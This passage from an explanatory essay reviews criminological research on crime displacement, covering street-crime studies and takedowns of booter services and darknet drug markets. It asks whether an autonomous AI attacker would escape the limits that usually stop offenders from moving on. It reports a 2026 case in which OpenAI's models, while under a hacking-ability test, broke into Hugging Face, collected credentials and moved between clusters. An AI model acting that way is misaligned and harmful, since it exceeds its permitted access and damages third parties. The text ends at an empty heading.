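# Would the limits on crime displacement hold for an AI attacker?

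## What crime displacement is and why it is usually limited

Crime displacement is the shift of crime to another place, time, target, method or offence, or to other offenders, because of a preventive measure. For example, when a supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter might travel to another supermarket, steal from a different kind of shop, or start paying. The first two would be displacement. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, uses this example and considers it unlikely that he would travel to a distant store. Researchers find displacement in only about a quarter of their tests for it, and where it occurs, it tends to be smaller than the accompanying drop in crime.

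The usual explanations for limited displacement are that people tire, know only some places, have learned only some skills and do not want to go to prison. An AI system that carries out attacks by itself may not share those limits, so the reassuring findings about displacement might not apply to it.

Displacement is also the standard objection to situational crime prevention, which means reducing crime by changing the opportunities for it instead of changing offenders. Much of this prevention is hardening, which means making targets more difficult to attack by adding protections in advance, such as locks, software patches or identity checks. If every thwarted offender moved to another target, hardening would protect only the customer who paid for it.

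### Six forms and an opposite

In *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, Barnes credits five forms of displacement to a 1976 article by the criminologist Thomas Reppetto and a sixth to Robert Barr and Ken Pease in 1990.

- Place: in the early 1990s New York police sent narcotics teams into neighbourhoods with heavy drug dealing, and the dealers moved from the kerb into the foyers of apartment buildings. The case appears in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, a lesson from a manual for crime analysts.
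- Time: Detroit ordered juveniles to stay at home between ten at night and six in the morning. Afternoon crime then rose from 13 to 22 percent of all reported crime, according to Hesseling, in *Displacement*, a review of 55 publications.
- Target: when Britain required steering locks on new cars, thieves turned to older cars without them, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* recounts.
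- Method: London post offices put screens between cashiers and customers. Some robbers switched to threatening staff with guns from the far side of the screen, and Hesseling notes that these attempts failed more often.
- Offence: police patrols in busy places might push pickpockets into shoplifting, an example from EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing by the European Crime Prevention Network.
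- Offender: police arrest a drug dealer and somebody else takes over the corner. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* prefers to call this replacement, and keeps the word displacement for changes that offenders make so that they can go on offending.

The forms of displacement can combine. A burglar may move to a new neighbourhood, use new tools and work at a different hour, all in response to one set of window locks. This makes displacement very difficult to rule out. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* quotes a passage in which Pease imagined burglars scattering into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing. Each of those crimes would rise so little that even total displacement would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in the crime rate.

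How common displacement appears also depends on its definition, and Barnes concludes that the choice can make it look impossible, inevitable or anything in between. For example, a burglar might give up on a locked house and rob someone a month later. He would not count as displaced in one well-known study of burglars, which counted an offender only if he would commit another offence on the same day, but he would under the widest definition, which includes anyone who ever offends again. The finding that displacement is usually limited therefore applies to the shifts that researchers have looked for, and they have looked at moves in space far more than at changes of method.

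Sometimes a measure has the opposite effect to displacement, and crime also falls beyond the places, times or targets it covered. Clarke and Weisburd called this diffusion of benefits and traced it to two processes, deterrence and discouragement. In an example of deterrence, a bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The children who did the damage knew about the cameras but did not know which buses had them. Discouragement occurs when an offender decides that the reward no longer justifies the trouble. On one British housing estate, coin-fed gas and electricity meters drew many burglars. A project replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the estate, probably because burglars could no longer count on finding a coin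 meter in any given home.

Both processes depend on offenders not knowing which targets are protected. Someone who could check every bus or every house with no effort or risk would have kept targeting the unprotected ones.

### The driven offender and the choosing one

The fear that crime always moves comes from an older view of offenders, which criminologists call "hydraulic". In this view, a person with criminal tendencies will offend somewhere, so blocking one crime only leads to another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes two versions. In the first, the urge to offend builds up until the offender acts on it. The Center finds no evidence for this. In the second, addicts and professional criminals need a certain income from crime and will find some way to get it. The Center replies that addicts adapt to shortages by using smaller amounts or drugs they like less, and that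 bank robbers can get by on less money, as other people do when business is bad.

It is unclear how many scholars ever held the hydraulic view in its pure form. Barnes searched the literature of the 1980s and early 1990s for its defenders and found its arguments mainly in the writings of people who wanted to refute them. But practitioners treated the view as common sense, and some police and officials used it to argue against prevention projects.

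In routine activity theory, at the other extreme, the amount of crime depends as much on suitable targets and capable guardians as on the number of likely offenders. Removing targets or adding guardians should therefore reduce crime without displacing it. The rational choice account sits between the two. Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke, the criminologists who developed it, treat each crime as a decision in which the offender weighs effort, risk and reward, perhaps quickly and badly. When a preventive measure changes one of these, he decides again, and he moves to another crime only if it is still worth it compared with his outside option, meaning what he would gain by giving up the crime and doing something else. In Finsbury Park, a London neighbourhood with a street prostitution market, prostitution had been a fairly easy way to earn money. After police closed streets and stepped up patrols,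 it no longer was, and many of the women there seem to have left the trade altogether.

Cornish and Clarke (1987) argue in *Understanding Crime Displacement* that one crime can replace another to the extent that the two share "choice-structuring properties". These are the features of an offence that matter to an offender when he chooses, such as the size and form of the reward, the likelihood of being caught, the planning and skill required, and whether the crime is exciting.

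Motorcycle theft in Germany is an example. After Germany began fining riders without helmets, a thief who came without one risked being stopped within minutes, and motorcycle thefts fell. Thieves could have taken cars or bicycles instead, but car thefts rose only slightly and bicycle thefts fell. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither offers the thrill of a motorcycle, that cars are generally better secured and that bicycles are impractical for long trips. They give a similar account of suicide in England and Wales. After suppliers removed carbon monoxide from domestic gas, suicides by gas ended and few people turned to other methods. The same reasoning explains why displacement at first wiped out most of the gain from steering locks in Britain. Many older cars had no lock, and they gave a thief nearly everything a new car did.

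Choice-structuring properties describe a crime in relation to a particular offender. A fraud that requires fluent German and some accounting is a good substitute for shoplifting only if the shoplifter has both skills. An attacker with more capabilities therefore has more substitutes available.

### What holds people back

Four explanations for limited displacement recur in this literature. The first is that finding and preparing another crime takes time and effort, which an offender will accept only if the reward is large enough. Even a determined offender who loses his usual opportunity has to look for a new one, and he commits fewer crimes while he looks.

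Familiarity further limits where offenders go. Most offences take place within the offender's awareness space, the places he knows from daily life, such as the streets around his home and workplace and the routes between them. Unfamiliar places are riskier and take work to learn, so displacement becomes less likely with distance from the original site. Criminologists call this pattern familiarity decay.

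Offenders' limited skills also restrict displacement. They learn their methods from friends and from their own earlier crimes, and most know how to commit only a few kinds of crime. The less a new crime resembles the old one, the less likely they are to take it up, at least in the near term.

Fear of punishment also limits displacement. Each new offence carries a risk of arrest, and offenders have trouble judging that risk in unfamiliar areas. Many overestimate it and avoid even unprotected targets.

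These explanations overlap (part of the problem with an unfamiliar place is that it takes more effort), and they leave out motive and the supply of targets. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects addicts, career criminals and people who steal for money to look for alternatives when the situation changes, and expects opportunists and people acting out of anger to stop. Suitable targets also cluster in certain places. According to the Center's *Step 48*, when police suppress a hot spot, the other places with suitable targets are either hot spots already or hidden from offenders because they are far away or do not look promising. Neither distance nor an unpromising appearance would hinder an attacker who does not have to travel and can examine many targets with little effort.

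### An attacker that is not a person

From here on, "AI attacker" means an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of an attack without a person directing each one. Such attacks are criminal or accidental uses of AI agents, which PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes as systems that handle tasks for people while working on their own. An AI attacker's operator is the person or group that starts it and may be punished for doing so. Two cases from 2026 show why it matters whether the operator wanted the attack.

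In November, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used a system named exploit_agent to run what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. People chose this attack, and a court could in principle punish them. Any fear of prison they have still affects whether the attack takes place, even if the software has no such fear.

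The other case began in July, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the break-in as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI identified the intruder as its own models, which it had been running through an internal test of hacking ability, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill, not to rob Hugging Face, so no one was weighing the risk of arrest against the value of the stolen credentials. Fear of liability may still make a company run its tests more carefully,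 but it has no effect once the models are loose.

OpenAI expects AI-based attacks to become commonplace, according to *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026). Hardening one target lowers total crime only if the attacker does not simply move on to the next. As the four explanations show, when human offenders don't move on, it is in good part because of their own limits. If an AI attacker can examine the next thousand targets for a few dollars, knows a hundred methods and has nothing to fear, hardening that works well against people may do little more than change who is attacked. This is a conjecture, since no study found so far measures displacement by AI attackers. The evidence for or against it has to come from research on human crime, police shutdowns of online criminal services, and a small number of recent AI attacks.

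Criminologists have begun to ask whether their theories apply to AI agents. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) argues that the field should stop treating AI only as a tool and study AI agents as participants in society. He bases this on their ability to interact, act autonomously and adapt, and does not claim that they have beliefs or intentions. He distinguishes systems that people deliberately build for crime from "unplanned emergent deviance", which is harmful conduct that no one designed. He warns that the second kind creates a "liability gap" because it is difficult to trace blame to any person. The distinction fits the two cases of 2026 fairly well, but not exactly, because his second category concerns harm that emerges when several agents interact, whereas OpenAI's models were already taking a hacking test.

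His evidence that machines will come to behave unlike people is weaker. It rests largely on a formal argument that models trained on the output of other models drift away from human behaviour, and nobody has observed that drift in actual offending. He also discusses only theories of how people learn crime from one another, so he does not test rational choice theory, the main explanation of displacement. He is more definite that fraud and cyberattacks will change first, because they need no body, while burglary and robbery would have to wait for capable robots. For now, then, an AI attacker could move only to other computers and accounts.

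## How much street crime moves when it is blocked

To find out whether crime has moved, researchers compare crime counts from three areas before and after a preventive measure. Area A receives the measure. Area B is a buffer, usually a ring of streets around A, where displaced offenders would be most likely to turn up. Area C is a control, similar to A but far enough away that neither the measure nor displaced offenders should affect it, so its count shows the general trend.

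Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, combined these counts into one number, the weighted displacement quotient:

$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

The subscript 0 means before the measure and 1 means after. The top line is the change in crime in the buffer relative to the control, and the bottom line is the same change for the treated area. Suppose crimes in A fall from 100 to 60, crimes in B rise from 200 to 210, and C stays at 1,000. The top line is then 0.210 − 0.200 = 0.010 and the bottom line is 0.060 − 0.100 = −0.040, so the quotient is −0.25, which means that displacement to B offset a quarter of the reduction in A.

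A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the gain, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. A quotient below −1 means displacement was larger than the gain. A positive quotient indicates diffusion of benefits.

The result depends heavily on the control. Suppose the figures for A and B stay the same, but C falls from 1,000 to 900 because crime is falling across the city. Without the measure, A would then have dropped to 90 and B to 180. The measure prevented 30 crimes in A, but B had 30 more than expected, so the quotient is −1. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives a companion statistic, the total net effect, which expresses the result as a number of crimes prevented. It is 30 in the first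 example and zero in the second.

A control area that is too close to the treated area causes a different error. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, crime falls from 100 to 75 in the treated area and rises by ten in the area next to it. An evaluator who uses the neighbouring area as the control will assume that the treated area would also have gained ten crimes without the measure, and credit the measure with preventing 35. If those ten crimes had moved from the treated area, the true figure would be 15.

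Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a measure only if crime fell in the treated area, since otherwise there was nothing to displace. When the fall is very small, a trivial change next door can produce an enormous quotient. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, concluded that nobody could construct a confidence interval, or margin of error, for the quotient and proposed a different statistic that allows one. The margin matters in the worked example, where the ten extra crimes in B might be due to chance. If crimes occur independently, a count of about 200 typically varies by about 14.

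### What the reviews found

The best-known review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, many of which tested for several forms of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing counts 572 tests (the journal abstract gives 574) and breaks them down as follows.

| What might change | Tests | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
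|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The 26 percent is the share of tests in which evaluators saw some displacement, not the share of blocked crime that moved. A test that found a handful of extra thefts counts as much as one that found a near-total shift. Only 13 of the evaluations had the data to compare how much crime moved to other places with the gain from blocking it. When displacement occurred in these, it was smaller on average than the gain.

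Nearly half of the tests in the table are for crime moving to another place. The highest rate, for crime moving to another time, is based on 11 positive results. The table has no row for new offenders replacing old ones.

Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. John Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993, and Barnes reports that 18 showed no displacement and only three showed a substantial amount. Hesseling found no displacement in 22 of the 55 publications he reviewed and some in the other 33. He writes that no study reported complete displacement, but one of his own summaries seems to describe something close to it. New York put 100 additional officers into a single precinct, and the evaluator concluded that a rise in crime in one neighbouring area offset the reduction. In another of his cases, some robbery moved from buses to the subway. After New York's buses began requiring exact fares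 in 1969, bus robberies fell by 98 percent, while the growth in subway robberies doubled from 46 percent a year to 92 percent.

A more recent review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, searched the literature up to March 2021 and found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies, or 55 percent, a much higher share than Guerette and Bowers found. Part of the gap is probably due to how the reviews counted. If a study tested for four forms of displacement and found one, CREST would count the whole study as positive, whereas Guerette and Bowers would record one positive result in four tests. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it, compared with 27 percent of tests in the older review. These percentages are shares of studies or tests, so they are not much use for estimating how much crime moves.

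Meta-analyses, which pool the sizes of effects instead of counting positive results, are better suited to that question. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) pooled 16 evaluations of policing aimed at particular places and found that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. A newer analysis covers 65 evaluations of hot spots policing, which concentrates police on the small areas with the most crime. On average, crime fell modestly in the treated places, and the benefits tended to spread to nearby places.

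Displaced offenders may have gone further than the evaluators looked. Studies of crime-prevention measures that cover larger areas partly test this, because offenders would have to travel further to escape them. The review *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* examined 43 such studies and again found that displacement was not common. Evaluators of Britain's New Deal for Communities, a programme to improve deprived neighbourhoods, examined 383 buffer zones and found spatial displacement in 2 percent, diffusion in 23 percent and no sign of either in the rest.

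### Jersey City: a study built to find displacement

Most evaluations tested whether a measure worked and examined displacement as an afterthought. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2006) reports on a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that made displacement the main outcome. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) explain that they chose sites where displacement would have a good chance of appearing. They wanted high-crime areas whose surroundings had some crime, but not so much that newly arrived offenders would go unnoticed. They also preferred crimes that people commit for money, because they assumed these offenders would feel pressure to continue.

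One site was a street prostitution market, and the other had heavy drug dealing and violence. At the first site, police arrested women and their clients, fenced off a wooded area and worked with groups that offered drug treatment and other help. At the second, a nine-officer narcotics team took over an area that previously had two officers, and prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders. Two rings of buffer streets surrounded each site, one next to it and one further out. Commanders kept extra policing out of the rings, and project officers who made an arrest there had to justify it.

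Trained observers then watched single blocks for 20 minutes at a time, more than 6,000 times, and saw no sign at either site of crime moving into the surrounding rings. Prostitution at the target site fell by almost 70 percent in the first month, from about three events per observation to one. It also fell in both rings, by between 38 and 64 percent after adjustment for citywide trends. Observed drug activity fell by 55 percent at the other site in the first month. It declined in the rings around that site too, but they had so little drug activity to begin with that this could have been chance.

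The researchers also interviewed 98 people whom police had arrested at the two sites. Only three prostitutes and six drug arrestees, about one in ten of each group, said they had moved their business elsewhere. Most of those interviewed lived close to where they worked and felt comfortable there. One woman said that in an area she knew, she could find somebody if she needed help. Drug sellers feared the people who already controlled other corners, and one said that working on someone else's turf is "how people get themselves killed."

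Some of the women gave up prostitution, and a number of offenders at both sites spent long periods off the streets after arrest. Since some of them had probably been working in the rings as well, their absence may explain part of the decline there. (Offenders' uncertainty about how far the crackdown reached may explain more of it.)

Offenders changed their methods more often than they moved elsewhere. Some women began making appointments with clients so they could stay off the street. Several shifted to working very late or very early, and one tried the drug trade, where her own addiction led to a conflict with her supplier. The observers could count only what was visible from the street, so they recorded a reduction when a woman moved her work indoors. Weisburd and colleagues argue that this is still an improvement for the neighbourhood, and they may well be right, but the 70 percent fall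 includes some prostitution that continued out of sight.

The researchers had planned a third site, for burglary, but dropped it because police applied the measures inconsistently. It would have been a useful comparison, because street markets may be unusually hard to move. Their sellers need buyers to find them, a constraint burglars don't have. Interviews with burglars suggest more movement. Hesseling describes a British study of 128 imprisoned burglars. Among those who had ever had to abandon a burglary, 43 percent said they had committed one elsewhere and 41 percent said they had given up, at least for a while. In a Dutch study, 72 percent of burglars who had failed to break into a house said they chose another. Hesseling warns that these were committed offenders. They were also describing their own behaviour from memory.

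### Bogotá: when the sample is large

The most serious challenge to the view that displacement is limited comes from Bogotá, Colombia. In 2016, Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 street segments (stretches of street between two intersections) to doubled police patrols, better lighting and cleaning, both or neither for eight months. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021) found no meaningful reduction in total crime and could rule out a reduction of more than 2 percent. It also found signs that crime, especially property crime, had moved to nearby streets.

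The detailed counts are in an earlier version of the paper, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019). Police nearly doubled their time on 756 street segments, from 92 minutes a day to 169. The two measures together prevented only about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets. After adding the effects on nearby streets, the researchers estimated that the city had about 800 more crimes than it would otherwise have had, with 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones. None of these totals is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the effects on property crime and violent crime is.

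The result also suggests why smaller studies might have missed displacement. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, puts the displaced crime in Bogotá at about 872 offences. The Bogotá experiment had nearly 78,000 other street segments within 250 metres of the ones it studied, so the increase was roughly one crime for every ninety segments over eight months, too small to notice on any single street. The median study of hot spots policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some studies looked only one or two blocks away. Blattman and colleagues conclude that substantial displacement is compatible with all the earlier studies taken together.

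They explain the pattern by motive, because a thief who sees a patrol still wants the money, while a fight that doesn't start tonight may never start. This would fit two other cases they cite, in which Mexican drug traffickers moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased and drunk drivers in India took other roads to avoid checkpoints.

However, the split between property and violent crime may not be real. Zhong (2024), in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, reanalysed the same experiment with a test designed to separate effects on nearby streets from effects on the treated streets. The test simulates many random assignments of the patrols and checks whether streets near the actual patrols had more crime than those assignments would lead one to expect. Contrary to the original finding, Zhong found displacement of violent crime, though only at the weak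 10 percent level of significance, and no significant displacement of property crime. The Bogotá results are too imprecise to be good evidence about which crimes moved, but they are good evidence that doubling patrols achieved little overall.

Other large studies leave the question open. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) describes a trial in Medellín, Colombia, in which researchers identified 967 hot spots among 37,055 street segments and assigned 384 of them to six months of additional patrols. According to Blattman and colleagues, that trial also found small direct effects and no sign of diffusion, with margins of error too wide to rule out displacement. In Dallas, violent crime fell by 11 percent in the targeted hot spots during the first year of a multi-year plan, and researchers found no spatial displacement.

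The Colombian trials weaken the claim that benefits usually spread. They are weaker evidence against the claim that displacement is usually partial, because the patrols prevented so little crime on the treated streets that hardly any could have moved.

### What the studies can miss

Studies of displacement can miss an offender who moves to a city whose police do not share their data, or to a crime that victims seldom report, such as shoplifting or internet fraud. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which gives both examples, accepts that the published rates may therefore be too low. If a thief switched from stealing cars to online fraud, nearly all of these studies would count the car thefts he no longer committed as crimes prevented.

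Adaptation can also take longer than the evaluation. In 1965 New York more than doubled its transit police and had them patrol the subway from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Robberies fell sharply by day as well as by night, a clear case of diffusion. But after about eight months they began to rise again, particularly in the daytime, which a six-month evaluation would have missed. In another project, gates blocked burglars' access to the backs of houses. After a delay, burglars began to use front doors more often, but burglary as a whole still fell substantially.

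Barnes adds that the published studies are a skewed sample, because promising programmes are more likely to be evaluated and successful evaluations are more likely to be published. Many of the studies also began with so few crimes that even a large shift would have been hard to detect.

Evaluators can also overstate displacement if they count a rise in nearby crime that has nothing to do with the project. During a police campaign in St. Louis, burglary rose for a time in the surrounding areas. The evaluator thought new houses and shopping centres were a more likely cause than displaced burglars.

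Attacks on computers pose a more basic difficulty because a server has no ring of streets around it. The formulas would still work, but somebody would have to decide which targets count as nearby. These might be other companies that run the same software, or other accounts whose owners reuse the same passwords. If the choice is wrong, the buffer will show no increase in attacks while they continue somewhere else.

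### Why a low rate does not identify its cause

Suppose a flawless study of a burglary project finds a quotient of exactly zero, meaning that burglary fell in the treated area and stayed level next door. The burglars may have found the next neighbourhood too much trouble, not known it well enough, lacked the skill to defeat its alarms, feared arrest there, or been in jail. Any of these would produce the same zero. The quotient would also be zero if some burglars moved in while local burglars took fright and stopped, and the two effects cancelled out.

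The differences between forms of displacement don't settle the question either. Hesseling noticed that offenders change the time, target or place of their crimes more readily than the method or type of crime, and he suggested that they choose whatever takes the least effort. But a burglar who works the same street two hours later also stays on familiar ground and uses the skills he already has, so limited effort, familiarity and narrow skills could each explain his choice.

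Interviews give better evidence of the causes, although people tend to give several reasons at once. The Jersey City drug sellers stayed where they were because they knew the area and because rivals would have attacked them elsewhere. The first reason is a limit on the seller's knowledge, but the threat from rivals would remain even if he knew every street in the city.

The sociologist Roger Matthews studied similar crackdowns on street prostitution in Finsbury Park and another part of London. Many women in Finsbury Park left the trade, but those in the other area, who were much more committed to prostitution, moved to other streets and, to some extent, other hours. Motive is a plausible explanation for the difference because the city and the approach were much the same, though two neighbourhoods are a very small sample.

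If the people in Jersey City stayed put because they knew the area, their low rate of movement is little evidence of how an AI attacker would behave, since it has no home neighbourhood. If offenders stay put mainly because good targets are scarce, the same scarcity could hold back an AI attacker. Online crime is a more informative test because it removes one limit, distance, and leaves the others in place. People who commit it can reach a victim abroad as easily as one next door, but they still get tired, know only certain methods and worry about the police.

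## What human criminals do when online services are shut down

Online crime removes distance, and it also weakens offenders' fear of punishment, because they are less likely to be arrested than on the street. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the Aftermath* that police who act against websites selling denial-of-service attacks tend to pursue the owners and leave the customers alone, because they believe most customers are minors. According to Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), Russia gives up expendable cybercriminals but shields ransomware groups that are useful to the state. Studies of online crime therefore suggest what happens when two of the four limits, familiarity with places and fear of punishment, weaken.

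### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks by subscription, often for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are gamers who want to knock an opponent offline, and some are teenagers trying to disrupt an online exam.

In many of these attacks, the booter sends a small request to a badly configured server and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the server sends its much larger reply to the victim. Researchers can count these attacks by running decoy servers, called honeypots, that appear open to this abuse and record the requests. They also collect the running totals of attacks that most booters display to attract customers.

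*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) fitted a statistical model to weekly counts of attacks recorded by honeypots from 2016 to 2019. Vu and colleagues did the same for 2021 to 2023, using two sets of honeypots, data from a security company, and the booters' own totals. The models estimate how many attacks there would have been without any intervention, given the trend and the season.

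| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize 49 booter domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
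| Police seize 13 booter domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | – | Vu and colleagues |

These figures are rough. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the trend and then matched those periods to events in the news, so something else may have caused some of the falls. Attacks also tend to drop around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper bound.

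The December 2022 operation is the best documented. Police seized 48 booters, about half of those then running, and redirected their visitors to a warning page that the researchers hosted. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours and most under almost the same name. Their owners announced the new addresses on the messaging service Telegram and gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. Even so, the returned sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones.

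Many customers may not have known where else to go. About 650,000 internet addresses connected to the warning page, three-quarters of them through only one of the seized sites. An address doesn't always correspond to one person, and some of these visitors may have known booters that police had not seized. Still, booter customers seem to have something like a small awareness space in most cases, made of websites instead of streets.

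Yet within about six weeks there were as many attacks as before. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters picked up the demand, or that customers found other services or methods. The booters' own totals support the new-booter explanation, because the two largest surviving booters grew no faster than before. By contrast, after the FBI closed two of the three major booters in December 2018, customers moved to the third, which ended up with about 60 percent of the market. Smaller booters gained customers too, sometimes so many that their sites stopped working properly.

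When police seized 11 booters in May 2023, nine of them for the second time, all 11 returned, half within 42 hours. The operation the previous December had probably already driven out the least committed owners. Some of those owners had written that the income was too risky, offered their code for sale or advertised for work as programmers, so they seem to have had decent alternatives. The trade has evidently survived, since police seized 27 more booters in December 2024 and another 53 domains in 2026, according to headlines listed by Aviatrix, a security company.

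Small obstacles stopped many customers. Collier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, after PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11 percent of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. The longest fall in the table followed the closure of the HackForums section where customers found and compared booters, even though this shut down no booters. British police also bought search adverts warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on American targets kept rising.

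Months after the seizures, one customer's account was still sending hundreds of attack requests a day to a booter that no longer existed. Vu and colleagues think it belonged to a reseller whose software kept placing orders without anyone checking the results. An ordinary program does not look for another supplier when its usual one disappears, so in this case automation prevented displacement. An AI attacker could notice the failure and look for an alternative.

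The honeypots may also have missed some displacement, because they record only attacks that bounce off other servers. From March 2019 the honeypot counts stayed flat while the booters' own totals grew. Collier and colleagues attribute the difference to booters switching to attacks sent directly from networks of hijacked computers. Vu and colleagues also had data on direct attacks, and found no such switch after December 2022. Direct attacks fell slightly too, though the change was not statistically significant.

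### Drug markets

Online drug markets, or cryptomarkets, look much like ordinary shopping sites. Buyers and sellers reach them through Tor, a network that hides their location, use bitcoin for payment, and know each other only by usernames and ratings. In October 2013 the FBI closed Silk Road, the first cryptomarket. Within six weeks the number of dealers had doubled on one rival and more than quadrupled on another.

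Operation Onymous in November 2014 was larger. Police in the United States and 16 European countries arrested 17 people and closed several markets, including Silk Road 2, Cloud-Nine and Hydra. Agora and Evolution survived. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, compared listings, dealers and customer feedback on these five markets before and after the operation. They matched dealers across markets by name and checked similar names by hand in case a dealer had added a character or two.

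Very few dealers seemed to move. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6 percent were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later, and 8 percent after twelve weeks. The surviving markets also lost dealers and attracted fewer new ones for a while, which Décary-Hétu and Giommoni interpret as diffusion of benefits. Sales fell for about nine weeks and then recovered. Two months after the operation, they were about twice as high as before it. Drug prices hardly changed.

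The 6 percent is a minimum for displacement, and the true figure could be far higher. It is hard to believe that more than nine in ten of the displaced dealers gave up while the trade doubled, although newcomers and existing dealers could have supplied much of the growth. A dealer who opened an account under a completely new name would count as having quit, as would one who went back to selling on the street or chose a smaller market. Dealer accounts are also short-lived even without a shutdown. A quarter of the dealers who had sold only on Agora and Evolution were not selling there four weeks later, though both markets had stayed open.

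*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers 39 markets over two years. The number of dealer names fell by 627 after the police operation Onymous and by 910 after Evolution closed in 2015. Evolution closed because its administrators stole their customers' money. It was the largest market by then, so the bigger loss is not surprising, but it shows that many dealers can disappear without a police operation.

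In *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (2017), Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin studied more than 1.5 million sales across the trade as a whole. They found no evidence that the two Silk Road closures or Evolution's collapse deterred buyers or sellers from trading online. New markets quickly replaced the old ones. LSE Business Review's *Dark web* (2017) charts the lifetimes of 83 such markets, some of which lasted only a few days, so buyers and sellers were used to moving.

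In the summer of 2017, police used displacement as a trap in Operation Bayonet. The FBI closed AlphaBay, the leading market, in early July and did not announce that it was responsible. Many AlphaBay users fled to Hansa, a market that Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days, switched off the encryption of private messages and collected users' details, including street addresses. They then closed the site and made the operation public.

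van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied the 220 sellers who joined the forum of the next refuge, Dream Market, that July and August. Half had previously sold on AlphaBay, 8 percent on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2 percent on Hansa alone. The other 40 percent had no traceable history. Two-thirds of the sellers with a history had kept both their username and their PGP key, a cryptographic key that lets customers confirm they are dealing with the same person.

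The timing of arrivals is more informative than the totals. Arrivals from AlphaBay rose steeply after it closed and had mostly stopped by late July. When police revealed the Hansa trap, arrivals from Hansa stalled and the number of sellers without a history rose. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of these were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities. A few had tried to do so and failed, for example by registering a new key with an old email address.

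But Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so it would have sent few sellers to Dream Market anyway. Some of the sellers without a history were presumably real beginners. Because van Wegberg and Verburgh started from the sellers who arrived, they could not tell how many stayed away. American officials said that AlphaBay had 40,000 sellers, and only about 130 of the 220 newcomers had a traceable history on AlphaBay or Hansa. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni started from the dealers who lost their markets, which partly explains why they found much less movement than van Wegberg and Verburgh did.

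The online drug trade also continued after Operation Bayonet. In June 2025 European police shut Archetyp, a market with more than half a million active users and over 17,000 listings. *An archetypal drug market*, from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes the closure as the latest in a series of European operations against large markets.

### Ransomware after LockBit

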